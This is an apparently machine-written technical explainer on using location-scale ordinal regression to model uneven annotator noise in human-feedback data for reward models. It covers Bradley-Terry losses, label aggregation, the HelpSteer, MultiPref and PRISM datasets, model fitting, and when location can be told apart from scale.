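# Modelling uneven annotator noise with location-scale ordinal regression before training reward models

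## What are reward models trained on, and why is the noise in it uneven?

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and each score is meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train the model on judgements from annotators, who rate or compare responses, and then use its scores to change how a language model behaves. Annotators make more mistakes, and disagree more with one another, on some responses than on others. Location-scale ordinal regression is a statistical method that can account for this. It uses ordered labels, such as "4 out of 5", to estimate a response's unobserved quality (its location) and how widely judgements spread around that value (its scale). The usual ways of training a reward model estimate only the location.

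Reward models do most of their work inside a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its early form, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) sets out, developers start from a language model that they have already trained on example answers. They collect human preferences over pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too, except that developers swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The optimisation step looks for the language model π that maximises

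$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The Kullback–Leibler term, KL, measures how far π has drifted from the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. Information about what people want enters only through r, so an error in the reward becomes an error in the target. Some later methods, direct preference optimisation among them, do without a separate reward model, but they still learn from the same pairwise comparisons.

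### Ratings, comparisons and graded comparisons

The simplest label is a rating of one response. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of an annotator who rates a sentence 4 out of 5 when it names Paris as the capital of France and mentions the Eiffel Tower. A binary comparison records which of two responses the annotator thinks is better. Lambert's annotator compares "Paris." with a longer answer that adds a date and the tower, and picks the longer one. A graded comparison also records how strong the preference is, so the same annotator might mark the longer answer as only "slightly better".

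Graded scales differ in whether they allow ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), leaving out zero so that annotators would look harder at small differences instead of declaring a tie. The public evaluation site Arena lets users declare a tie.

Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable, even when the same people supply both. Two responses can each deserve a 3 even though one is preferable. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate and compare the same pairs of responses. In 45.5% of the pairs that ended up with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on comparisons, reduced to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and keeps any ratings as supplementary data.

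### The Bradley–Terry model and its single noise level

To turn comparisons into rewards, developers mostly rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the log-odds of preferring response A to response B equal to the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the annotator did. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r the loss is

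$$L = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c)\,-\,r(x,y_r))}\right)$$

Only differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt matter. Adding the same amount to all of these rewards changes nothing, so rewards cannot be compared across prompts.

One way to arrive at the formula is to suppose that an annotator perceives the quality of each response with some random error and prefers whichever seems better at the time. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the Bradley–Terry probabilities result. A more general version has a precision s, the inverse of the scale σ:

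$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s\,(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

Bradley–Terry training sets s to 1 for every annotator, prompt and pair. The choice of 1 is harmless, since multiplying all rewards by a constant absorbs it, but using the same value everywhere is a restriction. Suppose two responses have true rewards that differ by 1, and the annotators are half as precise as the model assumes (s = 0.5). They will pick the better response 62% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model trained only on their labels will estimate the gap as 0.5, so the extra noise appears as a smaller difference in quality.

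The loss also gives a stray label a lot of influence. The size of a label's gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the probability the model assigned to the opposite outcome. If the model puts a gap of 2 between two responses, a label that agrees with its ranking produces a gradient of size 0.12, while a label that disagrees produces one of size 0.88, about seven times as large. This is true whether the disagreeing label came from a considered minority view or a misclick.

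Developers who train on ratings usually minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did in *HelpSteer2*. Squared error is the maximum-likelihood choice when the errors are normally distributed and all have the same variance, so minimising it also amounts to assuming a single noise level.

The Bradley–Terry probability can be interpreted in two ways. In the perceptual-error account, it describes one person who might answer differently on another day. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the annotator as a random draw from a population, so 62% means that 62% of people prefer A. The formula is the same in both cases, so even a reward model that fits it perfectly can't be used to tell whether individuals are inconsistent or people disagree with each other.

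### Noise that differs from item to item

Noise is heteroscedastic when its variance differs between observations. If a rating is the sum of a location μ and an error of typical size σ, this means that σ changes with the response, the prompt or the annotator. The invented ratings below show the simplest case.

| Response | Five annotators' ratings (1–5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
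| A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A reward model trained on the mean ratings will treat A and B as equally good, and treat both scores as equally certain. But a sixth annotator would probably rate A close to 3 and could plausibly give B almost any rating.

The ratings of B could have several causes. Some annotators may have been careless. The annotators may have different tastes, for example in length or tone. The prompt may have been ambiguous, so that they were in effect judging answers to different questions. Or they may use the scale differently, with one person giving a 5 only to a perfect response and another giving it to any acceptable one.

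### What aggregation throws away

Projects that collect several labels per item generally reduce them to one before training. For ratings, the obvious choice is the mean, which discards the last column of the table above. For comparisons, it is common to take the majority vote (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Diverging Preferences*). This discards the margin, so a pair on which four annotators agree gets the same label as a pair on which they split three to one. Zhang and colleagues object that majority voting treats dissent as noise when much of it reflects real differences in what people want.

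Many projects also drop the items on which annotators disagree most. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues began with three annotators per response and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. They then kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed the sample if those still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages of quality control, they excluded roughly half of the annotations.

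Under this rule, the three ratings of response B in best agreement are either 1, 1 and 3 or 3, 5 and 5. Both sets have the same spread and pass the 2-point limit, so B stays in the dataset with a mean of 1.7 or 4.3, depending on how the tie is broken. The record doesn't show that opinion was split in either case.

The choice of rule also determines which items are kept. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences and rounded the result to a whole number. They excluded the 22% of samples that rounded to zero, such as one with the labels −1, −1 and 1. A majority vote would have kept that pair and recorded a win for the first response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. This rule keeps only unanimous pairs when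 there are three votes, because two out of three is 67%.

Graded labels also lose detail when developers process them. Liu and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, Meta's open language model. Annotators marked four strengths of preference, but the developers merged the top two and discarded every pair in the lower two, even though annotators had spent time labelling them.

Some evidence supports filtering. Wang and colleagues found in early trials for HelpSteer2 that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. Their results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, fit that finding. A Llama 3 70B model reached 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, against 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, more varied responses and better instructions,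 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering. High agreement in a filtered dataset is also weak evidence, because removing disagreement raises agreement by construction. Filtering alone raised the agreement statistic in HelpSteer2-Preference (a weighted Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.88.

### The datasets that recur

Estimating spread requires individual labels, and few public datasets have many of them. Research on uneven noise in human feedback therefore keeps using the same few datasets.

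| Dataset | Size | Labels per item | Form of label | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | 3 to 5 | Five-point ratings, stored as 0–4 | About 1,000, all in the US |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | Graded, −3 to 3 | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Graded (clear or slight), ties allowed | 227 |
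| PRISM | 68,371 scored responses | 1 | Slider, 1–100 | 1,500, from 75 countries |

HelpSteer2 was first released with only aggregated labels. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations, including those for the pairs that the filter had removed, for a total of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators are still hard to compare because, as Wang and colleagues note, there were so many of them that any two rarely judged the same items.

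*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to science, programming and 13 languages other than English, with specialist annotators for each. These annotators may have used the scale unevenly, since labels for general, science and programming tasks cluster around −2 and 2, while those for multilingual tasks cluster around 0. One company supplied the multilingual annotators and another supplied the rest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the second company trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, but note that easier prompts could also explain the pattern.

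Each pair in MultiPref has two labels from annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to study preference strength, notes that it records the time spent on each annotation. The paper reports that about 26% of the annotations are ties and excludes them from training and evaluation.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to write their own prompts, many on values or controversial subjects, and to rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numerical score. Each score is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Participants gave about 45 scores each on average, enough to learn something about how a person uses the slider. But no two participants scored the same response, so PRISM has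 no direct record of disagreement over an item. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise within each person's scores and makes scores harder to compare between people.

### Human labels beside AI-generated ones

Language models now produce many of the labels that annotators once did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the cost of a human comparison at 2 to 5 dollars and that of an AI judge at a tenth as much. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 version), it is not known how the largest developers divide the work between people and models, and many newer teams use no human data at all. Some developers still use human labels. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages workers. For its open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a reward model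 that reasons in writing before it scores, using HelpSteer3, human votes from Arena and newly collected human preferences. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers increasingly reward correctness directly. Human judgement matters most where no such check exists, as in writing an engaging story, an example Wang and colleagues give in the HelpSteer3 paper.

Estimates of how well AI judges match people vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 85–90% agreement, while *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports 68% on 155,577 Arena comparisons, excluding ties. Part of that shortfall must come from the human votes, since a single Arena vote is a noisy label. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated data as low in noise and high in bias. It also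 says that mixed pipelines send hard or sensitive cases to people. If so, the remaining human labels probably come from the items on which judgements vary most, and they are combined in training with AI labels that have a different noise level and their own biases.

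## How does a location-scale ordinal model work?

A location-scale ordinal model lets the noise level vary, unlike squared error and the Bradley–Terry loss. It also doesn't assume, as squared error on ratings does, that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The model starts from a description of how an annotator chooses a rating.

### From a latent value to a rating

Suppose that an annotator who reads a response forms an impression of its quality, and that this impression is a number Y\* on a continuous scale. Nobody observes Y\*, which is why statisticians call it latent. It has a systematic part and a random part:

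$$Y^* = x'\beta + \varepsilon$$

The list x contains the covariates, which are measured features of the observation such as the length of the response, whether it contains a factual error, and which annotator rated it. The list β contains one coefficient for each covariate. The location, x'β, is the sum of the covariates, each multiplied by its coefficient. The error ε is a random draw from a distribution centred on zero, and F(t) is the probability that ε is no greater than t.

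The annotator reports only a category from 1 to K. The model therefore divides the latent scale at K − 1 thresholds, θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θ_{K−1}. The rating Y equals k when Y\* falls between θ_{k−1} and θ_k, and the outermost categories extend to minus and plus infinity. A rating of k or lower means that Y\* ≤ θ_k, which is the same as ε ≤ θ_k − x'β. This gives the cumulative model:

$$P(Y \le k) = F(\theta_k - x'\beta)$$

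The probability of a rating of k is P(Y ≤ k) minus P(Y ≤ k − 1). The fitting procedure estimates the thresholds together with β, so the categories can have different widths. For instance, if annotators almost never give a 5, the top threshold is high.

Analysts usually choose one of two distributions for ε. The standard normal distribution gives the ordered probit model. The logistic distribution, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}), which also appears in the Bradley–Terry model, gives the ordered logit or proportional odds model. In the logit model, increasing a covariate by one unit changes the log-odds of a rating above k by that covariate's coefficient, for every k. The two distributions have similar shapes, but the standard logistic has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so logit coefficients are larger than probit ones for the same data.

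### Letting the spread vary

In the cumulative model, ε has the same spread for every observation. The location-scale model multiplies it by a scale σ that depends on covariates:

$$Y^* = x'\beta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \sigma = \exp(z'\gamma)$$

A rating of k or lower now means that ε ≤ (θ_k − x'β)/σ, so

$$P(Y \le k) = F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k - x'\beta}{\exp(z'\gamma)}\right)$$

Here z is a list of covariates for the scale and γ holds their coefficients. The lists x and z can share all, some or none of their covariates. For human feedback, z might contain an indicator for each annotator, the topic of the prompt or the length of the response.

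A scale must be positive, and exp(z'γ) is positive for any value of z'γ, so the fitting procedure can search over γ without restrictions. The exponential also makes the covariates' effects multiplicative. A coefficient of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the scale for each unit of the covariate, and −0.69 halves it. When z'γ is 0, the scale is 1 and the model reduces to the cumulative model. Christensen (2016) points out in *A Tutorial on fitting Cumulative Link Models with the ordinal Package* that only ratios of scales can be estimated from ratings, not their absolute size, so z has no constant term.

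With plenty of data and a correct model, the estimates are close to the true values. Gambarota and Altoè, in *Location-Scale Ordinal Models*, simulated 100,000 five-point ratings from two groups whose locations differed by 0.5 and whose scales were 1 and 2. The fitted model estimated the location difference as 0.49 and the log of the scale ratio as 0.69, which matches the true value of log 2 to two decimal places.

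Peter McCullagh introduced the location-scale ordinal model in 1980, in the paper that also popularised the proportional odds model. Cox (1995) developed it as a generalised non-linear model in *Location—scale cumulative odds models for ordinal data*. Social scientists call it the heterogeneous choice model or the heteroscedastic ordered logit or probit. In signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise, the probit version with two groups is called the binormal model.

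McCullagh illustrated the model with records of the eyesight of 3,242 men and 7,477 women, graded in four categories. About 48% of the men were in the best or the worst category, against 37% of the women. Tutz and Berger (2016) reanalysed the data in *Separating Location and Dispersion in Ordinal Regression Models*. A proportional odds model found no significant difference between the sexes and fitted badly, with a deviance (a measure of misfit) of 128.4. Adding one parameter for dispersion reduced the deviance to 5.9. The men's eyesight was about as good as the women's on average but varied more, and a model with only a location parameter cannot represent that difference in variation.

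### Equal quality, unequal mean ratings

For example, two responses might have the same latent quality, a location of 0.5. Annotators rate both from 1 to 5, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and normally distributed errors. The errors have a scale of 1 for the first response and 2 for the second.

The probability of a 1 for the first response is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (−1.5 − 0.5)/1 = −2, which is 0.023. For the second response, the cutoff is (−1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −1 and the probability is 0.159. Repeating the calculation for the other thresholds and taking differences between successive results gives the full distributions.

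| Scale | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .023 | .136 | .341 | .341 | .159 | 3.48 |
| 2 | .159 | .150 | .192 | .192 | .309 | 3.34 |

The responses are equally good, but their mean ratings are 3.48 and 3.34. The extra noise spreads impressions in both directions, but an impression far above the top threshold still counts as a 5, while those on the low side have more room and become 1s and 2s. In this example, the location coincides with the threshold between 3 and 4, so exactly half of the ratings are 4 or 5 in both rows and the extra noise distorts the mean without changing that share.

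Noise pulls mean ratings towards the middle of the rating scale, so it raises the mean for poor responses and lowers it for good ones. At a location of −0.5, the mean rises from 2.52 to 2.66 when the scale parameter increases from 1 to 2. At a location of 0, the mean stays at 3 for any scale parameter.

The distortion can reverse a ranking. A response with a location of 0.4 and a scale of 1 is worse than the noisy response in the table, but its mean rating, 3.38, is higher. A reward model trained on mean ratings would therefore learn to score the worse response higher. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the means above are what an unlimited number of annotators would produce.

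The standard deviation of the ratings is also an imperfect guide to the latent scale. The latent scale doubles between the rows of the table, but the standard deviation of the ratings rises only from 0.99 to 1.45, again because the rating scale has ends.

### Why ignoring unequal spread biases the coefficients

In ordinary linear regression, an outcome's expected value is x'β however noisy the outcome is. Noisier observations scatter more widely around the same line, so the least-squares coefficients are still unbiased. However, the estimates are less precise than they could be, and the usual standard errors are wrong.

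The latent values in an ordinal model are not observed. The data identify only the ratio (θ_k − x'β)/σ, so a large σ looks the same as a small coefficient. Tutz and Berger work out the case of one binary (0/1) covariate that affects both location and scale. A model that omits the scale effect then estimates roughly β/exp(γ) instead of β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, that is 0.5/4.48, or 0.11. In their simulations, estimates from a model without the scale effect were close to zero in this case, too large when γ was negative, and unbiased when γ was 0.

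This effect, which also halved the estimated reward gap in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, can distort comparisons between annotators. If an analyst fitted a separate ordinal model without a scale term to each annotator's ratings, an annotator whose scale was twice another's would seem to care half as much about factual errors, even if an error lowered latent quality equally for both.

This problem arose in a sociological study by Paul Allison of promotions from assistant to associate professor, which Tutz and Berger (2019) describe in *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression*. Published articles appeared to count much more for men than for women, but Allison showed in 1999 that unequal residual variances could have produced this difference. The data covered 301 men and 177 women, according to *Ordinal regression models*, a 2008 presentation to users of the statistics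 program Stata.

Training on ratings with squared error would not avoid the bias. Least squares gives an unbiased estimate of the mean rating, but the worked example shows that the mean rating itself depends on the spread. The reassuring result about linear regression would apply if annotators could report Y\* directly.

### Fitting the model

The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which looks for the thresholds and coefficients that make the observed ratings most probable. For ratings y₁, …, y_n the quantity to maximise is

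$$\ell(\theta,\beta,\gamma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left[F\!\left(\frac{\theta_{y_i} - x_i'\beta}{\exp(z_i'\gamma)}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{\theta_{y_i-1} - x_i'\beta}{\exp(z_i'\gamma)}\right)\right]$$

Each term is the log of the probability the model assigned to the category the annotator chose. In the five-category example, a rating of 1 contributes −3.8 if the scale is 1 and −1.8 if the scale is 2, so an unexpected rating is evidence for a larger scale. A rating of 3 contributes −1.1 at scale 1 and −1.7 at scale 2, which is evidence for a smaller scale. The scale estimate balances these contributions over all the ratings that share that scale.

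A larger scale also reduces the influence of a stray rating on the estimated quality. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the location measures this influence. For a rating of 1 in the same example, its size is 2.4 at scale 1 and 0.8 at scale 2. Because the model learns the scale from the data, it can give stray ratings less weight without anyone deciding in advance which ratings to discard.

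The R package ordinal is widely used to fit these models. Its function clm takes one formula for the location and another for the scale. Christensen explains in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* that it maximizes the likelihood with a version of Newton's method that shortens any step that overshoots. Without scale effects, the log-likelihood of the usual logit and probit models is concave, so any peak the search finds is the highest. Adding scale effects removes this guarantee. The program starts from the estimates of a model without them, and users can plot slices of the likelihood around the solution to check that it is a peak.

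The package's standard example shows how much harder it is to estimate a scale than a location. Nine judges rated the bitterness of eight bottles of wine from 1 to 5, giving 72 ratings. The producers had made half of the bottles at a warm temperature and half at a cold one. Christensen estimates that warmth raised the location by 2.63, with a standard error of 0.69, so the warm and cold wines clearly differed in bitterness. The estimated scale was 1.10 times as large for warm wines as for cold ones. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm was 0.29, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.62 to 1.96. Judgements of warm wines could therefore have been a good deal more consistent than those of cold wines, or only about half as consistent.

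The estimated scale also depends on the shape chosen for F. In another of Christensen's examples, 185 people tasted packet soups and gave six-point ratings of how sure they were that a sample was the reference product or a test product. In a probit model, the estimated scale was 22% larger for test products (p = 0.001). When Christensen replaced the normal distribution with a skewed one, there was no longer evidence of a difference in scale (p = 0.54), and the skewed model with a constant scale fitted about as well as the normal model with two scales. Ratings of language models might well have skewed errors, since a response can fail badly in more ways than it can excel. An analyst who finds unequal scales with one F should therefore try others before attributing the result to the annotators.

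### Random effects, Bayesian fitting and shrinkage

Human feedback has a structure that the wine example handles only in part. The same annotator rates many responses, and several annotators rate the same response. A model suited to this gives each annotator a and each response i its own terms:

$$P(Y_{ai} \le k) = F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k - \mu_i - b_a}{\exp(u_a + v_i)}\right)$$

In this formula, μ_i is the quality of the response, and b_a is the annotator's tendency to rate high or low, with severe annotators having low values. The spread depends on u_a, which is high for annotators whose ratings scatter, and on v_i, which is high for responses that divide opinion. Estimating all of these as unrelated coefficients would take thousands of parameters, so statisticians usually treat them as random effects. For example, they assume that the values of u_a come from a normal distribution and estimate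 its variance.

The ordinal package can't fit this model because neither of its functions for random effects can give annotators random scales. According to the package manual, *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (Christensen, 2023), clmm allows crossed random effects, such as those for annotators and responses, but no scale effects. The older function, clmm2, allows scale effects but only one random term, which must be in the location.

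Bayesian software is more flexible. The R package brms, which Christensen lists as a Bayesian alternative, fits ordinal models with random effects and lets the user model the precision (the inverse of the scale) with its own predictors and random effects. Bayesian fitting combines the likelihood with prior distributions and returns a range of plausible values for each parameter. This range will be wide for an annotator with few labels, which is useful to know before relying on the estimate.

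Random effects also shrink uncertain estimates towards the average. Maximum likelihood with a separate scale for each annotator can give extreme estimates when labels are scarce. For example, if an annotator has rated three responses and each time chose the category that contains the response's location, the likelihood keeps rising as the annotator's scale falls. The estimate therefore goes to zero, and the annotator appears infallible. Three unexpected ratings would make the same annotator appear very unreliable.

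With random effects, the estimate of an annotator's log-scale is approximately a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the mean over all annotators. The weight on the person's own estimate is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

where τ² is the variance of log-scales between annotators and v is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. Suppose that τ is 0.3, so that a typical annotator's scale is about a third above or below the average. If Y\* were directly visible and the locations known, v would be about 1/(2n) for an annotator with n labels. Take someone whose raw estimate is twice the average scale. With 10 labels, w is 0.64 and the shrunken estimate is 1.56 times the average. With 100 labels, w is 0.95 and the estimate is 1.93 times the average. Actual ratings carry less information than visible latent values would, so real estimates shrink further.

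### Rival ordinal models

If a proportional odds model fits badly, analysts can extend it in other ways. The table lists the main ones, using the notation above.

| Model | P(Y ≤ k) | What a covariate can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, location only | $F(\theta_k - x'\beta)$ | Location |
| Location-scale | $F\big((\theta_k - x'\beta)/\exp(z'\gamma)\big)$ | Location and scale |
| Location-shift | $F\big(\theta_k - x'\beta + (k - K/2)\,z'\alpha\big)$ | Location and the distance between thresholds |
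| Category-specific | $F(\theta_k - x'\beta_k)$ | Each threshold separately |

Tutz and Berger proposed the location-shift model as an alternative to McCullagh's. It keeps the spread of the latent values fixed and moves the thresholds instead. When z'α is positive, the thresholds move apart and more ratings fall in the middle categories. When it is negative, they move closer together and more ratings fall at the extremes. Because the covariates enter as a plain sum, the model is a generalised linear model, for which reliable software and theory already exist. In simulations and in subsamples of the eyesight data, the two models fitted almost equally well.

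However, the location means different things in the two models, which matters for reward modelling. With the evenly spaced thresholds of the five-category example, a location-shift model can reproduce the probabilities for scale 2 exactly by halving the distance between thresholds (z'α = −0.5) and setting the location to 0.25. The response with scale 1 keeps its location of 0.5. Two responses that are equally good under the location-scale model thus receive different locations under the location-shift model, even though both models predict the same ratings. Anyone using the location as a reward has to decide which account of the annotators is right, and in a case like this they can't decide from the fit.

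The category-specific model, also known as the non-proportional odds model, gives every covariate K − 1 coefficients, one for each threshold. It can describe patterns that the other models miss, such as annotators who agree about which responses are terrible but not about which are excellent. But the cumulative probabilities have to increase with k for every value of the covariates, and the formula does not ensure that they do. Estimates can also diverge to infinity. No judge gave a cold wine a 5 or a warm wine a 1, and when Christensen gave temperature a separate effect at each threshold, the fitting procedure returned one threshold of 24.9 and no standard errors.

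An apparent category-specific effect is often a difference in scale. Gambarota and Altoè simulated 20,000 four-point ratings from two groups that differed in both location and scale. The fitted difference in log-odds between the groups was −0.04 at the lowest threshold, 0.52 at the middle one and 1.08 at the highest, which violates proportional odds. A five-parameter location-scale model and a six-parameter category-specific model fit these data indistinguishably (p = 0.83). In the soup data, one scale parameter likewise accounted for most of what a category-specific model could add.

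The location-scale model is also restrictive, because it assumes that covariates have additive effects on the log-scale. If inexperienced annotators were erratic only on difficult prompts, for example, the analyst would have to anticipate this interaction and include it. Tutz and Berger (2019) replace the sums with two decision trees, one for location and one for scale, which search for such interactions. They applied the method to a German survey of 2,935 people about confidence in the federal government. In the scale tree, men with low incomes were among the groups whose answers varied most.

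### How reliable are the estimates?

*A Simulation Study to Compare Inferential Properties when Modelling Ordinal Outcomes* (Inerle, Pauly and Berger, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of these models, and it gives reasons for caution. It compares the linear, proportional odds, category-specific, location-shift and location-scale models. The researchers first reviewed the psychological literature from 2014 to 2023. Of 396 papers with ordinal models of the kind they were studying, 205 used proportional odds and one reported a location and a scale parameter, so there is evidently little practical experience with the location-scale model.

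The simulations used data generated from each of the four ordinal models, so the true coefficients were known. The datasets had 250, 500 or 1,000 observations, 5 or 35 covariates, and 3, 5 or 7 categories. None, one or four of the covariates had real effects, which ranged from 0.1 to 2. The thresholds made the ratings uniform, skewed towards the top or irregular. These choices produced 4,032 settings, each repeated 2,000 times.

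The location-scale model failed to converge more often than any other model. In 807 settings, a fifth of the total, at least 20% of the fits failed, and in 66 settings every fit failed. Failures were most common with many covariates, few observations, few categories and large differences in scale. In one setting with 35 covariates and 250 observations, 12 of the 2,000 fits converged. The proportional odds model failed in fewer than 0.01% of fits in every setting.

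When the location-scale fits converged, their bias was moderate. They tended to overestimate both location and scale effects slightly, and the location bias grew with the size of the true effect. The location-shift model underestimated its dispersion effects by a larger margin. Larger samples reduced the bias of both models, though some bias remained at 1,000 observations.

Inerle and colleagues also measured the false-positive rate, which is how often a test at the 5% level detected an effect that did not exist. With 5 covariates and uniform ratings, the location-scale model's rate came close to 5% as the sample grew. With 35 covariates and 500 observations, it reached about 16% for both location and scale effects. Skewed ratings also raised the rate, but they raised it more for the location-shift model, whose dispersion test gave false positives about half the time with 250 observations.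 The proportional odds and linear models stayed closest to 5% overall.

Real differences in scale were easier to detect with more observations and more categories. The location-scale model detected them slightly better than the location-shift model with three categories, but slightly worse with seven when the effects were small or moderate. Skewed ratings made scale effects hard to detect with either model.

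On this evidence, the study recommends the proportional odds model as the default and models with dispersion only when there are strong reasons to use them. But one result favours the location-scale model in the situation that matters most for uneven annotator noise, where a covariate changes the scale and has no effect on the location. When the ratings were skewed, every other model reported a location effect almost 100% of the time. The location-scale model also reported one too often, but far less often than the others. As in the worked example, a model that can't represent a difference in spread has to represent it as a difference in quality when ratings are away from the middle of the scale. Ratings of a capable language model are likely to be skewed, because most of its responses will be good.

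The study may have made the location-scale model look worse than it would in careful use. Inerle and colleagues ignored the software's warnings, which they would not advise in a real analysis. They also left out Bayesian and random-effects versions, whose shrinkage is meant to deal with scarce data.

Human feedback datasets have far more than 1,000 observations, but the number of scales to estimate grows with the dataset. In HelpSteer2, a separate scale for each annotator would be estimated from about 64 helpfulness ratings, and a separate scale for each response from three. By comparison, the setting in which only 12 of 2,000 fits converged had seven observations per covariate. A scale for each response is therefore feasible only if the model predicts it from features that many responses share or shrinks it heavily towards a common value.

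## When can ratings tell a shift in quality from a change in spread?

Two sets of ratings may differ because the responses differ in quality, because judgements are more spread out in one set than in the other, or both. Whether an analyst can separate these explanations depends on the number of rating categories and how annotators use them.

### Why yes/no ratings are not enough

Suppose annotators mark a response only as acceptable or unacceptable, and 84% call it acceptable. In the location-scale model, the probability of "unacceptable" is F((θ − μ)/σ), where μ is the location, σ is the scale and θ is the single threshold. If errors are normally distributed, a probability of 16% means (θ − μ)/σ is about −1. With the threshold at 0, a location of 1 and a scale of 1 fit, but so do 2 and 2, or 0.5 and 0.5. More ratings would make the estimated proportion more precise but wouldn't show which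 location and scale are right, because one proportion can't determine two unknowns.

With K categories, each group's ratings give K − 1 free proportions, because the proportions sum to 1. The unknowns are the K − 1 thresholds, which all groups share, and a location and a scale for each group. The latent variable has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst can set one group's location to 0 and its scale to 1, which removes two unknowns. For two groups, the count is as follows.

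| Categories | Proportions | Unknowns | Proportions to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Three rating categories are just enough to tell a shift in quality from a change in spread, however many groups there are. Longer scales provide spare proportions, which the analyst can use to check the assumptions. If each group had its own thresholds, every extra category would add as many unknowns as proportions, so no number of categories would be enough.

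### Recovering the scale by hand

With three or more categories and known thresholds, the calculation takes two steps. Suppose that 15.9% of a response's ratings fall below a threshold at −1.5 and 50% fall below a threshold at 0.5. A standard normal variable falls below −1 with probability 0.159 and below 0 with probability 0.5. Therefore

$$\frac{-1.5 - \mu}{\sigma} = -1, \qquad \frac{0.5 - \mu}{\sigma} = 0$$

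The second equation gives a location of 0.5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives σ = 2/(0 − (−1)) = 2. These are the values for the noisier response in the earlier worked example. We can check them at the thresholds not used here, where the model predicts that 30.9% of ratings fall below −0.5 and 69.1% below 1.5. Both percentages match the table in that example.

The analyst doesn't need to know the thresholds if two responses share them. Suppose the normal scores (the values that a standard normal variable falls below with the observed cumulative probabilities) are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for the noisier response and −2, −1, 0 and 1 for the other. Plotting the noisier response's scores against the other's gives a straight line with a slope of one half, so the noisier response's scale is twice as large. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, since spacing only changes where the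 points fall on the line.

Observed proportions contain sampling error, so even with 100 ratings, the two-threshold calculation gives a 95% interval for σ of about 1.5 to 2.8. Few datasets have close to 100 ratings of one response, so in practice the calculation applies to groups of responses or to all of an annotator's ratings.

### What the calculation assumes

The first assumption, that the groups share thresholds, is easier to defend when the groups are kinds of response than when they are annotators. If the same pool of annotators rates two kinds of response, differences in the annotators' severity add the same extra spread to both. This makes the ratio of the two scales look closer to 1, but it doesn't create a difference where none exists. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the groups are the annotators themselves.

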